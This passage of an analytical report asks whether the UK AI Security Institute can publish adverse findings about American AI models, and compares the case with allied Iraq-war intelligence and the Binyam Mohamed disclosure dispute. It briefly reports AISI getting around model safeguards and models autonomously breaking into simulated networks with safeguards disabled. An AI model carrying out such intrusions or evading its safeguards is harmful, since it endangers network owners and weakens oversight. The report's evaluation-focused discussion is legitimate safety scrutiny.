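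Other evidence suggests that the loss of access was not retaliation. Anthropic announced in September that it would assess the transcripts from AISI's test, and it published the result alongside AISI's own. On 9 September it also promised "wide-ranging access" to the evaluator that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. A company punishing AISI for exposing Mythos 5 would have had little reason to help explain the model's behaviour or to offer another critic access. The US government relaxed its position after the Astra finding, which would have given it a new reason to hold firm if it had been punishing criticism.

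The June controls would be an odd way to punish one British institute, because they cut off every foreign user and hurt an American company's business. A supporter of the retaliation theory could still cite the assertion in the House of Lords that AISI had got around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. If that was right, an adverse finding existed before the controls. But weak safeguards might also have prompted Washington to restrict the models on security grounds, which would not be retaliation.

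The evidence for a general US-first policy is better. The June controls applied to foreigners in general. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and a senior official gave nationality as the reason for the September request. ENISA also went without Mythos 5.1, even though it had only just begun testing Mythos 5 and so had no critical results to be punished for. The comparison is imperfect, because ENISA had waited months for the older model and had less reason to expect the new one at launch.

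The policy explanation also has weaknesses. Officials who wanted to punish AISI could have given the same reason. The White House reversed the rule 17 days after the press reported it, so the rule may have been improvised. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested another motive, that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Some American politicians resent British regulation of online speech, but no public evidence connects that dispute to Britain's loss of access to the models.

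Anthropic's decision can't be separated entirely from the government's wishes. Semafor wrote that the company had "declined" to submit its model, and OpenAI's different choice at about the same time shows that companies had some discretion. But Anthropic's launch announcement already mentioned coordination with the US government over who could have the model. Nobody has disclosed when the White House first made its request. Anthropic complied if the request came before 1 September, but may have anticipated what Washington wanted if it came later.

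The company had a strong incentive to do either, because it was trying to repair relations with an administration that had forced it to withdraw two models in June. On 1 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" because it had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said the company remained a supply-chain risk, a designation it had received after refusing to let the military use its models without limits. Sharing Mythos 5.1 with a foreign government against Washington's wishes could have harmed Anthropic more than disappointing AISI would.

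The most likely explanation is therefore that Anthropic chose to follow a loosely applied American policy. Retaliation is still possible, and even the suspicion of it could make AISI more cautious.

### Parliament and the letter to the prime minister

Ministers and Parliament could in principle learn about findings that AISI does not publish, but AISI's relations with Parliament were strained in the same weeks. In a letter dated 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Byrne, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left the committee's July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way.

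The delay began before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so the loss of access can't have caused it. The July incident may have taken up much of AISI's time. But the committee wanted the meeting to gather evidence for an inquiry into AI and work, and a slow response to Parliament is hard to reconcile with AISI's openness on its blog.

Even a prompt meeting would have limits, because AISI is part of a government department and, under long-standing rules, British civil servants give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers. An official would need ministers' agreement to tell MPs about a finding that ministers preferred to keep quiet. MPs can still press the government itself. A letter published by UK Parliament after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face asked ministers whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new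 legal requirements.

AISI reached ministers more easily. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned of AI outpacing human control. One cause they gave is that companies now use AI to build their next models, and they pointed to evidence that this is speeding up development. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these will work for more powerful systems.

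The Prime Minister's Office published the letter within a day of its date, which shows that AISI can get a grave warning to the head of government and the public very quickly when the government wants to use it. Burnham, who was preparing for Britain's G20 presidency, wanted to use this one, and quoted it while proposing four principles for AI. One was that independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks. Byrne's transcript records him calling AISI "a global asset". The letter's rapid publication is weak evidence of how ministers would treat a finding that complicated their relations with Washington.

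### The models released in November

The Next Web proposed judging whether the exclusion was an exception by whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before launch. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of that month. The public record doesn't establish whether AISI received any of the three before launch.

AISI did test GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, gives results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger defences than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

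GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The simulation had no security team trying to stop the model, and a set-up error gave it a head start. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, reports that the testers also disabled the safeguards, so the results don't describe the product customers use.

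Those disabled safeguards show that OpenAI was again giving AISI special access to a new model, since ordinary customers can't switch them off. It is unclear when that access began. AISI published about two weeks after the launch, and runs of several hours each could fit into that time, but it may equally have begun testing before release.

AISI does not appear to have published any results for Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In its post on Zero Energy, AISI says only that it expects to test other companies' models in future. Anthropic may not have supplied its new models, or AISI may have tested them in other ways and kept the results private.

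### What published findings cannot show

AISI published at least three critical reports on named American models between August and October, but without a complete list of its tests and their results, outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld others.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September and published the finding on supply-chain attacks that month. In December it added that the model could also break into AISI's hardest simulated network. A reader in October could have thought AISI was being open about Astra without knowing that a second important result would follow. AISI may have run the later test only in November, in which case it withheld nothing, but this isn't clear from the two publications.

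The published findings may also differ in kind from the unpublished ones. The September and October reports concern what models do without being told to. The unconfirmed claim in the House of Lords was about ways around a model's safeguards, which AISI has more reason to keep secret.

Softened wording would be even harder to detect, because the public sees only final texts. The caveats in AISI's August report are accurate and important, but they also made the report less damaging to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell whether an earlier draft was blunter.

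An independent reviewer with access to AISI's records could answer some of these questions. In August AISI said it intended to have METR review the July incident and that the two were still settling the scope. A review limited to that incident could establish whether AISI reported it fully, but would not examine AISI's other tests.

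## Allied intelligence assessments before the 2003 Iraq war

Inquiries, leaks and released documents have revealed what several allied intelligence services told their governments before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and where doubts about Iraq's weapons dropped out before they reached the public. Outsiders can now compare at least part of that private intelligence with the public claims, which they can't do with AISI's findings.

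The American and British governments argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to President Bush, concludes that American intelligence agencies were wrong about all three. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no significant stocks and no revived nuclear programme. Any allied assessment that cast doubt on the American case was an adverse finding.

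| Country | What analysts thought in private | What the government said or did | When the public learned of the doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | No convincing sign of revived nuclear or chemical programmes | Stayed out of the war | Mostly in 2020 |
| Australia | One agency grew more certain, the other remained sceptical | Said Iraq had the weapons and joined the invasion | 2003–04 |
| Germany | Serious doubts about a key source | Opposed the war, but its service let Washington use the source's claims | 2004–05 |
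| Netherlands | More reserved than ministers | Gave political but not military support | 2010 |
| Denmark | No reliable information that Iraq had usable weapons | Said it knew Iraq had them and joined the invasion | 2004 |

### Canada kept its disagreement from Washington

Canada shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. At the end of August 2002, the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, a small office serving the Canadian prime minister, led an assessment of Iraq's weapons for all of Canada's intelligence agencies. Alan Barnes, who ran the office's Middle East work, later published a study of the office's record, based on released documents and interviews with 11 managers and analysts. The Canadian Press described the study in a 2020 report carried by the radio station CKOM. Barnes was also judging his own work, since he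 had drafted 21 of the office's papers on Iraq and supervised 20 more.

Barnes set out the analysts' reasoning in the NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*. They thought any weapons left from before the 1991 Gulf War would be few and probably unusable. They doubted the American evidence of a nuclear programme because Iraq would have needed far more equipment and raw material than the scattered items Washington cited, and could hardly have hidden all of it. They also saw no convincing sign of new chemical weapons production. Biological weapons were harder to assess because a laboratory is easy to conceal, and the analysts could not rule out that Iraq had smallpox.

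Canada normally shared almost all its intelligence assessments with its Five Eyes partners, but it marked the secretariat's papers on Iraq "Canadian Eyes Only" to avoid disagreements with American intelligence that would add to the political strain. After the invasion, American officials announced that two captured trailers were mobile biological weapons plants. Canadian defence scientists, working with British colleagues, concluded that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. They also marked their report "Canadian Eyes Only" because it contradicted the American assessment.

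One Canadian paper that did reach Washington supported the American case. In it, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, which works closely with American agencies, wrote that Saddam Hussein seemed eager to acquire a nuclear weapon quickly. The service withdrew the paper after the secretariat objected, but the Americans already had it and took it to mean that Canada agreed with them. Barnes thinks the service's managers and analysts were probably uncomfortable disagreeing with the United States. He could not check this against the service's other papers because it had refused to release them.

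The secretariat faced similar pressure from Canadian officials, though not from ministers. Some feared that even a different analysis would damage military and intelligence ties with the United States. Others asked why they should believe a tiny office over the vast American intelligence community. The analysts held their position partly because allied colleagues privately shared their doubts. CKOM reports that Barnes consistently saw allied analysts express reservations and avoid firm judgements in conversation, while the classified papers their agencies sent to Ottawa were firmer but still acknowledged gaps. Their governments' public statements expressed no doubt.

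The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, told allied leaders that he was unconvinced by the evidence. In his memoirs he recalls telling Bush in September 2002 that it was "very shaky". Chrétien's foreign policy adviser remembered that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, was "mad, mad, mad" at one meeting and insisted that both governments were getting the same reports.

After Canada announced that it would not join the invasion, the United States sharply reduced the intelligence on Iraq that it sent to Ottawa. The cut affected reports from human sources, while the flow of intercepted communications barely changed. According to the NATO Association of Canada, Washington reversed the cut several months later, as the faults in its own intelligence became clearer. The episode shows that a dominant partner may restrict access after a disagreement. It does not show how Washington would have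 treated analytic dissent alone, because Washington was reacting to Canada's public refusal to fight and had never received Canada's dissenting assessments.

Analysts at the Canadian secretariat could also be sceptical without obstructing their own prime minister, an advantage that many dissenting analysts lack. Sayle (2010), in *But he has nothing on at all!*, found that Chrétien had reacted against the war early and that officials' advice only reinforced this view.

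### Two Australian agencies read the same reports

Australia offers a closer comparison because two of its agencies received nearly identical material and had the same ally. The Office of National Assessments advised the prime minister, and the Defence Intelligence Organisation served the defence department. Australia depended on partner agencies for about 97% of its intelligence on Iraq, according to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD's *Intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction* (2003), tabled in March 2004.

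Reporting increased tenfold from September 2002, but most of it was of unproven quality. Sources with a record of reliability supplied 11% of reports in the first eight months of that year and 22% in the months before the war. The other 78% came from untested, uncertain or unexplained sources.

The agencies largely agreed until 12 September 2002. In July they had jointly described the evidence of a nuclear programme as "patchy and inconclusive". *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community*, a chapter of the committee's report, compares their later wording. On 12 September the Office of National Assessments saw no firm evidence that Iraq was making new chemical or biological weapons. The next day, an unclassified paper described Iraq as "highly likely" to have such weapons. The foreign affairs department had requested the paper for ministers' speeches, and the foreign minister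 addressed Parliament on Iraq four days later.

The office explained that the second paper was for public release, but the committee was not satisfied, since removing secrets from a paper does not require strengthening its conclusions. The stronger conclusions resembled those in a forthcoming British dossier, but the office said it had not seen the dossier until almost a week later. The committee suspected that the office's analysts had responded, perhaps unconsciously, to the direction of government policy. It acknowledged that the excerpts it received might exaggerate the change. It had extracts from only 14 of the defence agency's more than 189 assessments.

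The Office of National Assessments was cautious again on 20 September 2002, when it reviewed the British dossier, but then became more assertive. By 31 January 2003 it was writing that Saddam "must have WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). The defence agency reported on 31 December 2002 that it knew of no current production of chemical weapons and no production of biological weapons since 1991. On 10 March 2003, nine days before the war, it noted that inspectors' documents had not confirmed the existence of mobile biological weapons plants. The agency was still partly wrong, because it thought Iraq probably had a limited chemical stockpile and had kept biological agents.

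The defence agency was more sceptical than the Office of National Assessments, but legal independence does not explain the difference. The law barred anyone from directing the office's conclusions but gave the defence agency no such protection. The defence agency's director attributed its scepticism to its insistence on reliable evidence. The agency also had 142 analysts to the office's roughly 36. The two sections of the office that covered Iraq had three analysts between them, who also had other work. The committee added that troops rely on the defence agency's assessments in battle, which gives its staff a practical reason to be accurate.

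Ministers could avoid the doubts of Australia's two assessment agencies by quoting foreign intelligence. On 4 February 2003 the prime minister, John Howard, cited British and American judgements that were more definite than those of the Australian agencies. The Office of National Assessments checked that his speech quoted the foreign judgements correctly, but did not question them, because it had not seen the underlying evidence. In January both Australian agencies had also received a classified American paper that recorded a dispute over whether Iraq had tried to buy African uranium, but neither told ministers about the dispute.

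Australian analyst Andrew Wilkie resigned from the Office of National Assessments on 11 March 2003 and publicly argued that Iraq did not pose enough of a threat to justify war. He had been about to join a team monitoring the conflict, although the government said Iraq had not been his main subject. Wilkie later told the Parliamentary Joint Committee on ASIO, ASIS and DSD that foreign reports seldom came with adequate notes on their sources, and that government pressure had sometimes biased assessments. The committee found no evidence of pressure from ministers. Its evidence, particularly its figures on untested sources, supports his complaint about source notes more strongly than his claim about government pressure.

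A second inquiry, led by the former intelligence chief Philip Flood, reported later in 2004. The Arms Control Association quotes its finding that Australian assessments were "more cautious" than British and American ones and closer to the known facts. Dawn reports that Flood also cleared politicians of pressuring the agencies but criticised the agencies for not properly challenging assumptions and sources. Flood assessed Australian intelligence as a whole, so his praise doesn't explain why the two agencies diverged.

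### The German warning about Curveball

The most important claims about biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American officials codenamed Curveball. He had sought asylum in Germany, where the foreign intelligence service, the BND, handled him. He described truck-mounted factories that made biological weapons and said he had witnessed an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers. He had invented the story. Travel records later showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time, and former supervisors told investigators that his office had dismissed him in 1995.

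Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned the Iraqi defector known as Curveball and passed its notes to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let the Americans question him themselves, telling them that he would refuse to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English. An American official met him once, in May 2000, to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The test was inconclusive, but the official found that Curveball appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English.

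The WMD Commission, which refers to the BND only as a foreign service, found that the restricted access made Curveball harder to assess but did not excuse the failure to try. The Pentagon's officers considered themselves a mere "conduit" for his reports. Some contrary evidence was available without an interview. By 2001, satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used. American analysts dismissed the images, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. When the CIA questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

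The BND gave its clearest warning about Curveball in private. In the autumn of 2002, the CIA official responsible for relations with the BND asked its representative over lunch for a meeting with Curveball. By that official's account, the representative replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, and said the BND would deny these doubts if anyone raised them publicly, because it did not want to be embarrassed. In December the BND again refused access to Curveball, but agreed that the United States could use his information in public if it protected the source.

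By agreeing to publication, the German service helped spread a claim it could not verify. But on 27 January 2003, a CIA office abroad passed on a more useful warning in writing. It reported that the service had been unable to confirm the information and described the source as "problematical". The Germans therefore shared their doubts with Washington but not with the public, and left American officials to decide what to do with them.

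Germany openly opposed the war but did not disclose the concerns of its intelligence service, the BND, about Curveball. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used Curveball's claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003. Three days later, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told an audience that included the American defence secretary that he was not convinced. The BND had not always been sceptical about Iraq, and in 2001 the press reported its estimate that Iraq could build a nuclear bomb within three years.

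In this case the stronger partner depended on the weaker one, because the United States needed Germany for access to the source. The commission concluded that American intelligence leaders should have pressed harder for an interview, even if doing so considerably strained relations with the foreign intelligence service. A powerful state can also be reluctant to risk goodwill over a difficult question.

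### How the CIA lost the warning

The German doubts reached the CIA but apparently not Powell, who spent several days before his speech trying to remove weak evidence from it. At a heated CIA meeting on 19 December 2002, an officer from the division that dealt with the BND argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically sound and supported by another source.

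The aide who had called the meeting trusted the analyst as the expert on the case. In his summary, the aide wrote that American intelligence had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and he mentioned the suggestion that the BND might be losing confidence in Curveball only in a later section. He planned to use the summary to brief the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, who later could not remember hearing of the meeting.

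The division chief said that in the final days before the speech he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that the night before it he mentioned problems with the German reporting to George Tenet, the CIA's director. McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. The WMD Commission did not establish exactly who knew what, but found that criticism of Curveball became milder when officials wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA.

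The American estimate of October 2002 concealed how weak the evidence for mobile laboratories was. It called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. It attributed the claims about the laboratories to multiple sources, although he had supplied about 100 reports and three other people had supplied one each. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had identified one of the three as a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his story in 2003.

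### Doubt left out by Dutch and Danish ministers

In the Netherlands, the intelligence services had doubts that ministers did not convey to parliament. A commission led by Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch supreme court, reported in January 2010 that the civilian and military services had little information of their own about Iraq's weapons and relied heavily on foreign reports. Their assessments were nevertheless more reserved than the government's statements. Ministers had used the parts that suited their policy of supporting Washington, which the foreign ministry had essentially settled in August 2002.

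The Dutch services lacked the means to test American claims but still expressed uncertainty about them, which is much of what an independent adviser should do. The public had to wait almost seven years for an inquiry to compare the services' advice with what ministers had said.

The Danish prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said in March 2003 that his government knew, rather than merely believed, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Frank Grevil, an analyst in the Danish military intelligence service, later leaked classified assessments to the newspaper *Berlingske Tidende*, which reported on them in February 2004. They showed that the service had no reliable information that Iraq had weapons ready for use. The assessments did not rule out such weapons, but they did not support the prime minister's certainty.

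A court convicted Grevil of breaching his duty of secrecy, and he received a four-month prison sentence on appeal. Prosecutors also charged two journalists and their editor, who were acquitted in 2006. Unlike Wilkie, who had resigned and given his opinion, Grevil supplied documents that let readers check a minister's claim.

### Why repeated reports are not confirmation

Hans Blix, the head of the UN weapons inspectors, later recalled that the French president, Jacques Chirac, told him in January 2003 that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other". The claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa is a good example. A foreign service had given the CIA reports, based on forged documents, about an Iraqi purchase from Niger. The British government published the broader claim about Africa, and Bush attributed it to Britain in a speech in January 2003. Australia's Office of National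 Assessments accepted the CIA's view, which resembled Britain's, as well founded because it was mainstream.

UN inspectors who examined the documents quickly identified them as fakes. One document referred to Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. Britain maintained that it had other evidence, so its claim may not have depended on the forgeries. But the Australian office could not count agreement between Washington and London as two confirmations unless it knew their sources were separate.

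Bayes' rule shows how much difference a shared source makes. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, so the odds are 3 to 7. Suppose also that each independent source is four times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. After *k* independent sources report it,

odds = (3/7) × 4ᵏ.

One source raises the probability to 63%, and four raise it to 99%. But if four services repeat one source, *k* is still 1 and the probability should stay at 63%. An analyst who counts services instead of sources will be almost certain of a claim that has a 37% chance of being false.

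An ally without its own source can still add evidence if it can test the original source. Suppose its checks expose a false story with probability *c* and never reject a true one. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that the story is true by 1/(1 − *c*). If *c* is 50%, the odds double, and a probability of 63% rises to 77%. The endorsement adds nothing if the ally cannot check the story, because *c* is then zero, or if it would endorse the story whatever its checks found.

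In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were typical of a fabricator, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Officially, it continued to support his reporting. A CIA aide's summary then cited the judgement of foreign services as a reason to trust him. Anyone who saw only the official positions would have counted the second service as a supporter, unaware that it had privately expressed serious reservations.

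Analysts could also treat public statements as new evidence. On 6 February 2003, the day after Powell's speech, the Office of National Assessments wrote that the intelligence he had released provided "confirmation" that Iraq had the weapons. The office relied on signs of Iraqi concealment, so it was not simply repeating Curveball's claims, but it had made no new observations.

The UN inspectors offered much more independent evidence. In four months they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no weapons of mass destruction. They could not prove that none existed, and Iraq had not accounted for all its old stocks. Even so, SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* argues that the US, British and other governments ignored much of what the inspectors had learned.

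The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. If five institutes repeat a developer's safety score without access to its model, readers still have only one measurement. The Network's 2024 pilot, by contrast, gave readers three measurements.

### Pressure, shared sources or error

Shared sources help explain how a mistake spread, but they can't fully explain why so many analysts believed it. Canadian analysts and Australia's defence agency worked from much the same material as their allies and were more sceptical. The NATO Association of Canada attributes part of the difference to assumptions. Many American analysts assumed that Iraq would rebuild its weapons as soon as it could, so they interpreted missing evidence as successful concealment, while the Canadians allowed that there might be nothing to find.

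Official inquiries mostly support the view that the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons came from ordinary analytic error. The WMD Commission found that American analysts had let a reasonable suspicion become a presumption, partly because they had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. But its mandate did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, and analysts may not have noticed subtle pressure or may not have wanted to admit to it.

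The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that American assessments had been fairly reasonable until 2002. The change that year is hard to explain by long-standing bad habits alone. Carnegie also argued that analysts must have felt pressure to reach more threatening conclusions because of conditions in Washington, including a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. The timing fits this argument, though new reports were also arriving quickly that year, and many were false.

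Britain's inquiries help separate the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction from the certainty with which ministers described them. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published in July 2004, found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the government's September 2002 dossier had left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence and that officials had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry, which reported in July 2016, found that neither the Joint Intelligence Committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

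Chilcot also described a case in which doubts about a source were not passed on, as had happened at the CIA. A British source had claimed in September 2002 that Iraq was producing chemical agents, and officials later noticed that the glass containers in the source's account resembled those in a Hollywood film. By February 2003 Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had concluded that its source was lying, but it did not tell the prime minister's office before the invasion.

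British analysts believed Iraq had banned weapons long before Blair promised Bush in July 2002 to be with him "whatever", so alliance pressure can't have created the belief. The 2001 estimate by Germany's BND is further evidence that pressure wasn't the main cause, because Germany later refused to support the war. Error and shared sources better explain why the services agreed in private.

Loyalty to Washington has more to do with what happened to the doubts that remained. It led Canada to hide its assessments from American colleagues, and it probably made Australian and Dutch ministers more willing to repeat American and British claims than their own analysts' reservations. But these ministers also wanted to justify their own policies, and the public record isn't enough to fully separate that motive from deference to an ally.

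Chilcot concluded that Britain's relationship with the United States was strong enough to bear honest disagreement. Canada's experience partly supports this, since within months Washington restored the intelligence it had cut. But Canadian officials could not have known that the cut would be temporary, and Washington relented only as it became clear that its own intelligence had been wrong.

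## Shared secrets and the threat to stop sharing them

In 2002, Canadian officials had to guess how Washington would react if they disputed its intelligence on Iraq. In 2008, American officials told Britain in writing that intelligence sharing could suffer if a British court published seven short paragraphs about a prisoner. The courts spent the next 18 months deciding how seriously to take that warning, and their judgments quote much of what the two governments said to each other.

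### How the control principle works

Under the control principle, also called originator control or the third-party rule, a state that receives intelligence from another does not publish it or use it in other ways without the supplier's consent. The High Court's *Mohamed, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (2009) treats this as a long-established convention between some states, including Britain and the United States, and not as a legal obligation.

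The supplier's control begins before it shares anything. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees American intelligence agencies. Its guidance, *ICPG 403.1*, generally lets them share intelligence with a foreign government only if they are confident that the government will protect the material and will not pass it on without the producing agency's approval.

The agency then marks the document with its classification and any further limits on who may see it. One such marking is ORCON ("originator controlled"). ODNI's *ICPG 710.1* covers the marking's use for material whose producer keeps control over who receives a document and how they use extracts from it.

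A foreign service that wants to publish a quotation from the document, or even a summary in its own words, must first ask the agency that produced it. Under ODNI's *ICPG 403.3*, even intelligence that officials disclose in an emergency keeps its original markings, and the foreign recipient should, where practicable, keep, return or destroy it as instructed.

The supplier has the final say because it knows which details are dangerous to reveal. Suppose a report describes a conversation between two men in a hotel room. The recipient may see nothing sensitive in it, while the supplier knows that only one waiter could have overheard them.

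But a supplier can also refuse for a bad reason, and the principle does not require it to prove that publication would cause harm. A report of the supplier's own misconduct therefore gets the same protection as the name of an agent. The principle can keep information even from the people who are supposed to supervise intelligence services. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists the third-party rule as a limit on oversight, since a supplier may regard a parliamentary committee as a third party.

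### Seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

Pakistani officials arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in April 2002. American officials questioned him in Pakistan, and in May an officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, interviewed him there. The United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay, its military prison in Cuba. By 2008 he faced terrorism charges and a real risk of execution, as Webber recounts in *Seven paragraphs which tell a sorry tale*.

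Mohamed asked the High Court in London to order the British government to hand over 42 American documents, which he hoped would show that his captors had mistreated him. He relied on a rule named after a 1973 case, *Norwich Pharmacal*. It lets a court require disclosure from someone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, if the victim needs the information to obtain justice.

The judges found in his favour on 21 August 2008. They removed seven paragraphs from the public version of their judgment at the request of the foreign secretary, David Miliband. The United States then agreed to give the documents to Mohamed's lawyers, so the remaining dispute was about what the public could read.

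The Court of Appeal's *Mohamed, R (on the application of)* (2010) reproduces the seven paragraphs, which summarise American reports to MI5. The Americans had deliberately deprived Mohamed of sleep and observed the effects, played on his fear that he would leave American custody and "disappear", and shackled him during interviews. They were also watching him for signs of self-harm. The judges concluded that the reports made all this clear to anyone who read them. If British officials had treated him this way, they would have broken undertakings Britain gave in 1972, after its interrogations in Northern Ireland.

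The paragraphs named no agent, place or secret method. They contained an adverse finding about the dominant partner, but they also raised the question of what MI5 knew when its officer interviewed Mohamed. The British government therefore had its own reason to want them kept secret, whatever Washington wanted. The High Court later considered this conflict of interest and found no evidence of bad faith.

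### What American officials had said

The High Court published or summarised six American statements about the case. Their wording became central to it.

| Date | Source | Stated consequence of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2008 | John Bellinger, State Department lawyer | Likely serious damage to US security, and it "could harm" intelligence sharing |
| By 5 September 2008 | Stephen Mathias, State Department lawyer | "Serious and lasting damage" to intelligence sharing |
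| 2 March 2009 | Hillary Clinton, secretary of state | None stated, but only the US should decide on releasing its intelligence |
| 30 April 2009 | CIA letter to Britain's Secret Intelligence Service | The relationship may narrow, and the CIA would review what it could share if Britain could not protect it |
| 12 May 2009 | Clinton | It would affect intelligence sharing |
| 30 June 2009 | James Jones, national security adviser | None added, but the CIA letter spoke for the government |

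On 4 February 2009, in their fourth judgment, the judges kept the seven paragraphs secret even though they thought the public interest otherwise favoured publication. They did so because the Bush administration had made clear that it would reconsider intelligence sharing with Britain, which could put British lives at risk. A breach of the control principle alone would not have persuaded them. The judges called the American position a threat. Miliband publicly disputed the word, and they replied that the difference was semantic.

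But George W. Bush had left office two weeks before the judgment. In December, Miliband's lawyers had told the court that the situation had not changed since Barack Obama's election. The judges took this to mean that Obama's officials stood by the threat, but Miliband meant only that the control principle still applied. Nobody in the British government had asked the new administration whether it would reconsider intelligence sharing. The administration's spokesmen had only thanked Britain for protecting American information.

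By the time of a hearing on 22 April, 11 weeks after the judgment, nobody had yet asked. British judges had withheld a finding because of a threat that, as far as the evidence showed, the American government of the day had not made. On 6 May, the judges announced that they would reconsider.

The CIA's letter had arrived by then. Miliband's lawyers argued that the court should read "could" in the letter's account of what might happen as "would", and that the government's experts were better placed to interpret it. The judges disagreed because the CIA had written the letter in ordinary English, with evident care, for a court to read.

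Clinton's statement on 12 May was firmer, but according to the British note of the meeting, Miliband had spoken first. He told her that Britain would keep arguing that giving away other people's secrets would seriously harm the intelligence relationship. She then said that release would affect intelligence sharing. The note doesn't show that he asked her for a threat, but her reply is weaker evidence than an unprompted warning because he had already told her which answer would support his case.

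The judges also thought Clinton had confused the seven paragraphs with the 42 documents, which did contain real intelligence. On 16 October 2009 they ruled that the paragraphs should be published. They accepted a small risk to intelligence sharing but found no evidence of a serious one. In April, Obama had released Justice Department memos that described the CIA's interrogation methods in detail, and the judges found it hard to believe he would punish an old ally for publishing less.

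They also rejected the claim that the control principle had no exceptions. Morton Halperin, a former American national security official, had testified that both governments understood that a court might order disclosure, and that American courts could also order the disclosure of British secrets. Miliband's lawyers did not challenge his evidence. The first judgment had already included American information about Mohamed's arrest, and nobody had objected.

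The judges valued publication and the intelligence relationship much as they had in February. In the inequality *b* > *qV*, only *q*, their estimate of the risk, had fallen. It fell because they demanded evidence and read the American letters themselves, which a minister anxious about an alliance has less incentive to do.

### The Court of Appeal and the draft that changed

Miliband appealed, and three senior judges unanimously dismissed the appeal on 10 February 2010. The government published the paragraphs the same day. UK Human Rights Blog's *Mutual confidentiality between intelligence services trumped by open justice requirements* (2010) explains that the judges gave weight to the seriousness of the torture allegations and to Mohamed's right to see the court's full reasoning. They also stressed that the essential facts were already public. An American judge, Gladys Kessler, had accepted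 Mohamed's account of his torture when she decided another prisoner's case in late 2009. The lord chief justice, Lord Judge, concluded that publishing the paragraphs could not "of itself, do the slightest damage to the public interest".

Mohamed's lawyers got the paragraphs published, but Miliband could also find something to welcome in the ruling. Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (2010) reports that he accepted it "in the light of disclosures in the US court" and told reporters that it upheld the control principle. He was partly right, because the judges had ordered the release of information that was no longer much of a secret. The ruling would be less help to a junior partner whose adverse finding nobody else had disclosed.

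The appeal also produced a rare public example of softened wording. Two days before the ruling, Miliband's barrister, Jonathan Sumption, wrote to ask the judges to reconsider a draft paragraph in which Lord Neuberger had criticised MI5. Neuberger rewrote it, assuming that Mohamed's lawyers had seen the letter and had no objection, but they did object. The judges recalled admitting that they had been "over-hasty" in a further judgment on 26 February, the Court of Appeal's *R (Mohamed) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2010). The final version restored a narrower criticism. If nobody had objected, readers of the milder text would not have known that a harsher one existed.

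### The Justice and Security Act 2013

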